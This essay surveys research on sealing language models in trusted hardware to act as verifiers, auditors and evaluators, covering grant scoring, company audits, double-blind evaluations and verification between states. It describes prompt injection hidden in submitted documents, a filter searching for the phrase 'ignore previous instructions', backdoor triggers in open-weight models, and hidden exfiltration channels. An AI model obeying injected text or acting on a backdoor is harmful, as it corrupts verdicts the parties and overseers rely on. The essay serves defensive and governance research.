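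Shumailov and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes, with a 10% chance of a connection between any two nodes, and asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether a colouring of each was valid. When the model answered YES, it was right 83% of the time (its precision), but it answered YES for only 14% of the valid colourings (its recall). Overall, 35% of its answers were correct.

These three figures determine v, the share of colourings that were valid. The model wrongly rejected 0.86v and correctly accepted 0.14v. Since 17 of every 100 YES answers were wrong, it wrongly accepted 0.14v × 17/83, or about 0.03v. The errors add up to 65% of all answers, so 0.89v = 0.65 and v is about 73%. With one colouring per graph, the approximate counts are as follows.

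| | Model answered YES | Model answered NO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid colouring | 102 | 629 | 731 |
| Invalid colouring | 21 | 248 | 269 |
| Total | 123 | 877 | 1,000 |

A program that always answered YES would have scored 73%, about twice the model's score. When the model accepted a colouring, it was right 83% of the time, which Shumailov and colleagues call relatively precise. That is only a modest improvement on the always-YES program, which would have been right 73% of the time. The model's NO answers were almost uninformative, since 28% of the colourings it rejected were invalid, compared with 27% of all colourings. As a verifier, the model would have accepted an honest prover about 14% of the time and a cheating one about 8% of the time.

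Many of the cases were also easy. About a third of random five-node graphs with this chance of a connection have no connections, so any colouring of them is valid.

The prompt may partly explain the errors. It describes a colouring as assigning each node a colour from 1 to 3, but its example uses colours 0, 1 and 2. If the test colourings also used 0, a model that took the instruction literally would have rejected most of them. The prompt also prohibited code and allowed only a verdict as output, so the model couldn't work through the connections one by one. The contradiction about colours couldn't go unnoticed in a circuit, because its designer has to define every input. Seven specialists wrote this prompt for a problem with an exact definition, and two companies describing a vaguer task could easily write a worse one.

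The paper's abstract says that TCMEs can already solve some simple classic cryptographic problems. The experiment doesn't support this, and the paper concludes from it that the models of the time were not capable enough. It responds that models more often wrote correct code for checking a colouring, but gives no figures. That result supports the paper's suggestion to have the model write a program wherever the task has an exact definition. Alice and Bob could read the program before either submits any data.

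The 2025 result is a poor guide to what a TCME could do now, because models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude formally proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In 11 days, Anthropic also used AI to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A model that can do this can write a short program that compares the colours at both ends of each connection.

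### Answers that depend on judgement

No program can check a verdict on two business plans in this way, and the evidence that models judge such questions well is more mixed. With all its protections on, TME's best model scored only 0.69 out of 1 for finding shared categories. Larger models would probably do better, but that task had an answer key, unlike a comparison of business plans. Bicakci cites a 2026 study by Sandström and Thelwall, which found that language models' scores for grant proposals agreed only partly with those of human experts. The models' scores also varied with a proposal's framing, its length and signs of the applicant's institution.

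Better cryptography won't fully solve this. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers claims that depend on an outside judgement or measurement. In one example, a company wants to convince a partner that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A dishonest company could pick any molecule and make up the results. To catch it, the partner would have to repeat at least one test, but requesting the test means submitting the molecule's structure, which is the secret. The paper turns this into a proof that no zero-knowledge method works for all such claims, however long the partner spends checking.

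The laboratory can solve this problem by signing each result, because the company can then prove that it holds genuine signatures without revealing the molecule. The judge could also be a model in trusted hardware that signs its own answers, which is roughly what TME does. But the partner still has to trust the judge's answer, because a signed opinion that a plan is risky proves only that the agreed judge gave that opinion.

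### Documents that contain instructions

The parties may also try to influence the model. Bob could end his business plan with a sentence telling the model to rate it as the safer investment. This is a prompt injection, and it's especially hard to detect in a TCME because Alice isn't allowed to read Bob's plan. Limiting the model's output doesn't help, since the false verdict is one of the permitted answers.

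Bicakci works through this problem in the case of a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. An applicant might hide instructions in white text, PDF metadata or comment fields. The proposed system hashes the original file, strips out everything a human reader wouldn't see, then hashes the cleaned version. It searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and for invisible characters, and writes a report of what it finds. A TEE then checks the hash of the cleaned text, adds the scoring criteria and runs the model.

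The result is a signed and timestamped bundle that links the original file, the cleaned text, the model, the criteria and the scores. If an applicant appeals, an auditor can confirm that the agency used the declared model on the file the applicant submitted. A human panel makes the final decision. Bicakci says that none of this shows the evaluation was fair.

The design comes without attack tests, and its filter would miss a visible, politely worded instruction. The design also screens proposals outside the TEE, which works because the agency is allowed to read them. A TCME would have to screen documents inside the environment, and TME's signatures could cover that step as they cover the monitor. The parties would also need to agree on how to handle a warning, because an honest plan from a company that sells protection against prompt injection might well quote the phrases the filter looks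 for.

Input commitments also help deter cheating. If Alice suspects that Bob cheated, the two could let an auditor read his plan, and Bob couldn't hand over a clean copy because its hash wouldn't match the one he committed to. This brings back a human third party, but only for disputes, and Bob would know in advance that his plan could be audited.

### Open weights and backdoors

The agency in Bicakci's design keeps its model and scoring criteria secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. In a TCME, the parties normally know the model and the prompt, since they all have to agree on them. Shumailov and colleagues argue that using TEEs in practice restricts the parties to open models, because full attestation requires them to share the weights and the code. They also warn that open models make it easier to prepare attacks offline.

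With the weights on his own computer, Bob can calculate how each change to his plan affects the chance of a favourable verdict. He can try a million versions, keep the most successful one and submit it once. If the weights were secret, he would have to send each attempt to the provider, which could notice and limit them. Schneier saw private testing as an advantage for honest parties, but dishonest ones can also use it to prepare an attack. Duddu and He assumed an attacker who knows the defences, but they tested attacks meant to extract secrets, so their results don't show how easily someone could change a verdict.

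Keeping the weights secret is more practical than it was in 2025. Bicakci's system seals them inside the TEE and publishes only their hash, and FlashProve can prove that a model with secret weights produced an answer. Either would show Alice that the same model handled every case, but she would have to rely on whoever had examined the model to know whether it's good. Bicakci prefers that an independent body keep the list of approved models, because an examiner that also ran the service would be vouching for itself.

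For questions of judgement, a model with open weights still seems better when the parties distrust the host more than they distrust each other. When one side has a lot to gain from a false answer and plenty of time to prepare, a secret model with an independent examiner is probably safer.

Even when the weights are public, inspection can miss a backdoor, which makes a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the input. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training, could add one. Attestation would still pass, because the expected hash would be that of the compromised model. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰ four-token sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

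The 2025 proposal assumes that earlier vetting has caught any known backdoor, so unknown ones could remain. It also assumes that monitoring tools can stop the model if they detect an attack, but a monitor like TME's wouldn't detect a false YES. A backdoor is useful only to someone who knows the trigger and can get it into the input, so Alice and Bob can reduce the risk by choosing a model released before their dispute began, from a developer with no stake in the result.

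## Using such environments to check compliance with AI rules

A regulator may want proof that an AI developer follows a rule, such as not training on customers' conversations. The developer will not hand over its code, its customers' data or its models' weights, because a leak could ruin the company. Two rival states that had agreed to limit AI would face the same problem and trust each other even less. A model in a sealed environment could read the secret material and report only whether the rule was followed.

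### Auditing a company's private systems

Shumailov and colleagues sketch such an audit for a simple rule against storing passwords unencrypted. The regulator and the company agree on a model and a prompt, and fix both in the system. The model can read the company's code and database but cannot change anything. It answers YES if the way the company stores private data would endanger customers after a break-in, and NO otherwise. The system alerts both sides to a YES. It should also send the regulator a signed NO after every clean audit, because otherwise silence could mean the company had switched the system off.

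Shumailov and colleagues' other example concerns attestation, which doesn't help users much if they aren't allowed to read the attested code. They suggest that a public model read the private parts of the code during attestation and check them against a list of the user's concerns. They call the result a "soft guarantee", which seems fair, since human reviewers have missed serious flaws in code they could read in full.

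Antony Rowstron of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has built a prototype that comes close to the regulator's audit, and describes how it works in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026).

1. The company hashes every file and sends the signed list of hashes to the auditor, a program built around a language model. The company can't swap a file after this.
2. The regulator's own AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones.
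3. For each question, the auditor searches and reads the files, with a limit of, say, 50 requests. It replies only true, false, unsure or error.
4. The auditor and the company both sign a running hash of everything that passes between them. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the company can decrypt.

Each reply is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and a limit of 40 questions caps the leakage at 80 bits per session. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit key but enough to reveal a short password. The company would also have to limit the number of sessions.

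Rowstron tested the prototype on the public code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The system checked whether the code implemented the paper and returned "yes" for 18, "partly" for two and "no" for one. Rowstron looked into the unexpected answers and thought they were correct. When he paired each program with the wrong paper, the system returned "no" all 21 times.

The system was much less reliable on vaguer questions: whether the code was complete, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers don't depend on the paper, so they should have stayed the same when Rowstron swapped the papers, but 18 of the 63 changed, including eight of the 21 on cryptography. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. But the system had at first reported faults in the cryptography of 14 programs, and a coding tool with full access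 to the files rejected four of those findings. In one case the source files were empty.

Rowstron used Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models would probably do better. But asking whether a company stores data dangerously is more like the cryptography question than the one about matching code to a paper. The prototype also only emulated a TEE and sent what it read to Gemini over the internet, so a real company using it would have shown its files to Google.

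### Checks between rival states

Two months before the TCME paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) described a similar idea for arms-control-style agreements. Suppose the United States and China agree not to build models with certain dangerous abilities. To test a rival's model properly, inspectors may need to run repeated experiments on it and retrain it, with direct access to the weights. Neither state would let the other's engineers do this, so the paper suggests that the two states jointly build an "Evaluations Bot" to do it. It presents the bot as one case of "AI-powered zero-knowledge work", in which an AI system handles sensitive data and outputs only a non-sensitive result.

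"Trusted Capable Model Environments" acknowledges that it uses "zero-knowledge" loosely. Secrecy would depend on how the bot's model behaves and what the system lets it output, not on a mathematical proof.

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such work as medium and estimated that development would take one to four years, which means it would finish between late 2025 and late 2028. They warned that a model capable enough for the task may not be trustworthy, and that models would have to become better at resisting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

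States would find it harder than companies to trust a model, because each state would suspect the other of planting a backdoor. They could use five models from five countries and release only the majority verdict. Three models would then need compatible backdoors to change the result. This wouldn't help if most of the models made the same error without any backdoor.

### Agreeing on the questions beforehand

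The "auditor in a box", an open-source prototype from 2026, puts an open model in a TEE and makes it follow a plan that both parties have signed. The plan specifies the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and what the TEE may release. Each party encrypts its data so that only the TEE can read it.

The designers intend the environment for repeated audits by an outside organisation. Suppose an AI lab has promised not to train on its models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. An auditor first spends time inside the lab, with access to its data and part of its code, and works out where a violation would show up. The auditor and the lab then write a plan for the environment to check for violations and release, say, one bit a week. The auditor returns periodically to check that the environment still receives data from the lab's real systems and to look for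 new questions. These visits are as important as the environment itself, because the weekly answer covers only the data the environment receives.

The prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE. This shows that the signing and encryption work, but not how often the verdicts are right.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026) applies the same scheme to an AI lab that monitors its customers. Labs scan chats for misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. Customers can't tell whether the lab is also scanning for political opinions, since it could do so just by changing the description of what to look for. Some companies therefore insist on zero data retention. The lab can then check each request only as it arrives, and it may miss a dangerous project spread over many harmless-looking requests.

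With verifiably scoped monitoring, the lab keeps the chats but encrypts them so that only the TEE can read them. The lab and the customer sign a plan that sets the scope, and the system rejects any query from the lab that falls outside it. If a query is in scope, an open model applies it to the chats, and a fixed program screens the result for personal data before the lab sees it. Both sides must sign again to change the scope.

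According to the paper's abstract, the system never evaluates out-of-scope queries. This claim is slightly too strong if a language model decides what is in scope, because a lab could try to word a forbidden query so that it passes. The customer also gives up real zero retention, since the chats still exist and someone who broke into the TEE could read them.

### Putting the examined model in the box

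In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that used a sealed environment differently, with people outside examining the model inside.

If an evaluator sends test questions to a developer's servers, they may end up in the next model's training data, which would make the test worthless. The developer, meanwhile, doesn't want to give the evaluator its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes putting the weights and the questions together in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that neither side sees the other's material.

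The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software used in both trials.

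*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Both sides check the TEE's attestation, upload their material and review each other's code, which runs only if both approve. Either side may black out secret parts of its code, provided the software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. In AVERI's test, AVERI staff decrypted and judged the model's answers. The output needs no one-word limit, because the evaluator is supposed to see the answers.

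Isaac and colleagues say without qualification that Google cannot see the questions, but the technical report gives less reason for confidence. Gemini ran on some proprietary code that AVERI could not fully inspect, and outsiders can't rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matches the published source. The TEE was also in Google's cloud, and a Google service signs and verifies the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival state presumably wouldn't. The public code auditor that Shumailov and colleagues proposed might help, since it could read the proprietary code inside the TEE and report whether that code could send the questions out.

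Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. A good test result also means little if the developer then releases a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting attested test results in a public registry, where users could confirm that they are talking to the model that passed.

### When neither side trusts the chips

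Trusting a TEE requires trusting its manufacturer. An American regulator might accept an Nvidia chip, but China has little reason to believe that Nvidia would or could resist American intelligence agencies. Inspecting the chip wouldn't rule out sabotage, because researchers have shown how to sabotage chips in ways that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) proposes a system that would let China, for example, inspect an American data centre without a chip that both countries trust.

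1. Simple devices on the network cables hash the traffic in and out of groups of AI chips. China receives the hashes, and the American operator keeps the traffic.
2. China later picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must load the matching traffic into a small, isolated group of machines on its own premises.
3. Each state has its own processors there. Both sets repeat the recorded computation and check whether it complied with the rules, using AI inspectors for questions of judgement. They then compare results.
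4. Only the result leaves. The operator sees everything the Chinese devices send and retransmits it with its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or wavelength of the light.

Cameras or guards monitor the equipment, and either side can take the simple optical parts to a laboratory for inspection. Each state then needs to trust only its own processors. The comparison works only if both sets of processors produce identical outputs, so the operator has to record details that affect the arithmetic, such as how many requests the processors handled together.

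Random checks can work well here because a cheating state has to escape detection every time. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false record, which is more plausible when the check repeats the arithmetic than when it relies on an AI inspector's judgement.

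*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a related system, in which the operator must show that randomly chosen outputs are close to what a permitted computation would have produced. If an approved model gave a token a 50% probability, that token can carry about one bit of hidden information. More predictable outputs make it harder to send out the results of a secret computation.

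Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in the paper, which is a working draft and a long way from a tested system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, says that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would use special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

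### Acting on a YES

Even on perfect hardware, a model's verdict may be too unreliable to act on. Suppose a model checks 10,000 training records for forbidden data. Five records break the rule, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most five correct ones, so a flagged record has less than a 5% chance of being a real violation.

Reducing the output to one bit makes this worse. If the environment releases YES whenever the model flags anything, a developer with no violations is almost certain to get a YES. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, that developer would get a YES 63% of the time. A regulator could not impose a fine based on a YES alone. It would need to see the evidence, which the developer may want to keep secret.

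One solution is to flag only the clearest cases and accept that the model will miss many violations. Scher and Thiergart point out that this can work for monitoring how people use a model, because serious misuse usually takes many queries and the monitor needs to catch only one. If it has an independent 10% chance of catching each forbidden query, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. With only five forbidden records, as in the example above, the chance is 41%.

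People could also review only the flagged records. If the developer committed to its data beforehand, it could reveal about 105 of 10,000 records and prove that the model had read these same records. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving flagged queries to a multinational committee, which would review them on computers with no outside connection. They still expect political and security difficulties, because even a few queries could contain state secrets.

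The auditor in a box has an appeals process that keeps the evidence inside. A developer who thinks a flag is wrong can submit more context or propose another question, and the model reassesses the flag under prompts that both sides have signed. A public record of failed appeals would expose anyone who kept rewording an appeal until it passed. The designers expect this process to resolve almost any dispute because a wrongly accused party will have evidence to clear itself. That seems too optimistic, since a developer accused of training on a stolen dataset may have no evidence that it didn't.

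Rowstron's encrypted log is another way to settle disputes, because the company can decrypt it in court to show how the auditor reached its verdict. A guilty company would rather keep it encrypted, so the regulator would need the legal power to demand the key, which a state does not have over a rival state.

### What the developer leaves out

The developer also controls what the auditor sees, and a truthful NO proves little if the data is incomplete. In Rowstron's system, the list of hashes stops a company from changing its files once the questions start. If the auditor finds a file that an earlier search should have found, it can stop the audit. But the company could leave a whole project off the list, and every hash would still be valid. If the company has to commit to the data before it knows what the regulator will ask, it is harder to choose what to omit, though it can probably guess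 if it knows the rule.

Compute accounting can narrow the gap. The developer declares how it has used its chips, inspectors verify the declarations, and both sides work out whether the remaining chip time is enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 7 million of them, only 200,000 remain, so a forbidden training run that needs a million could not have taken place on those chips. Inspectors might verify the declared work by repeating some of it in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

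This method works better for checking limits on large training runs than for checking rules about data, because retraining an existing model on a small set of forbidden records could easily fit within the 200,000 chip-hours left over.

It also can't account for chips the inspectors don't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording a cluster's traffic as evidence of how its operator used it, excludes undeclared chips from its scope, as does Cankaya. Scher and Thiergart would look for them by tracking chips through the supply chain and sending inspectors to data centres. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and interviewing people who work on AI projects, and rate both as highly feasible within a year because neither needs new technology.
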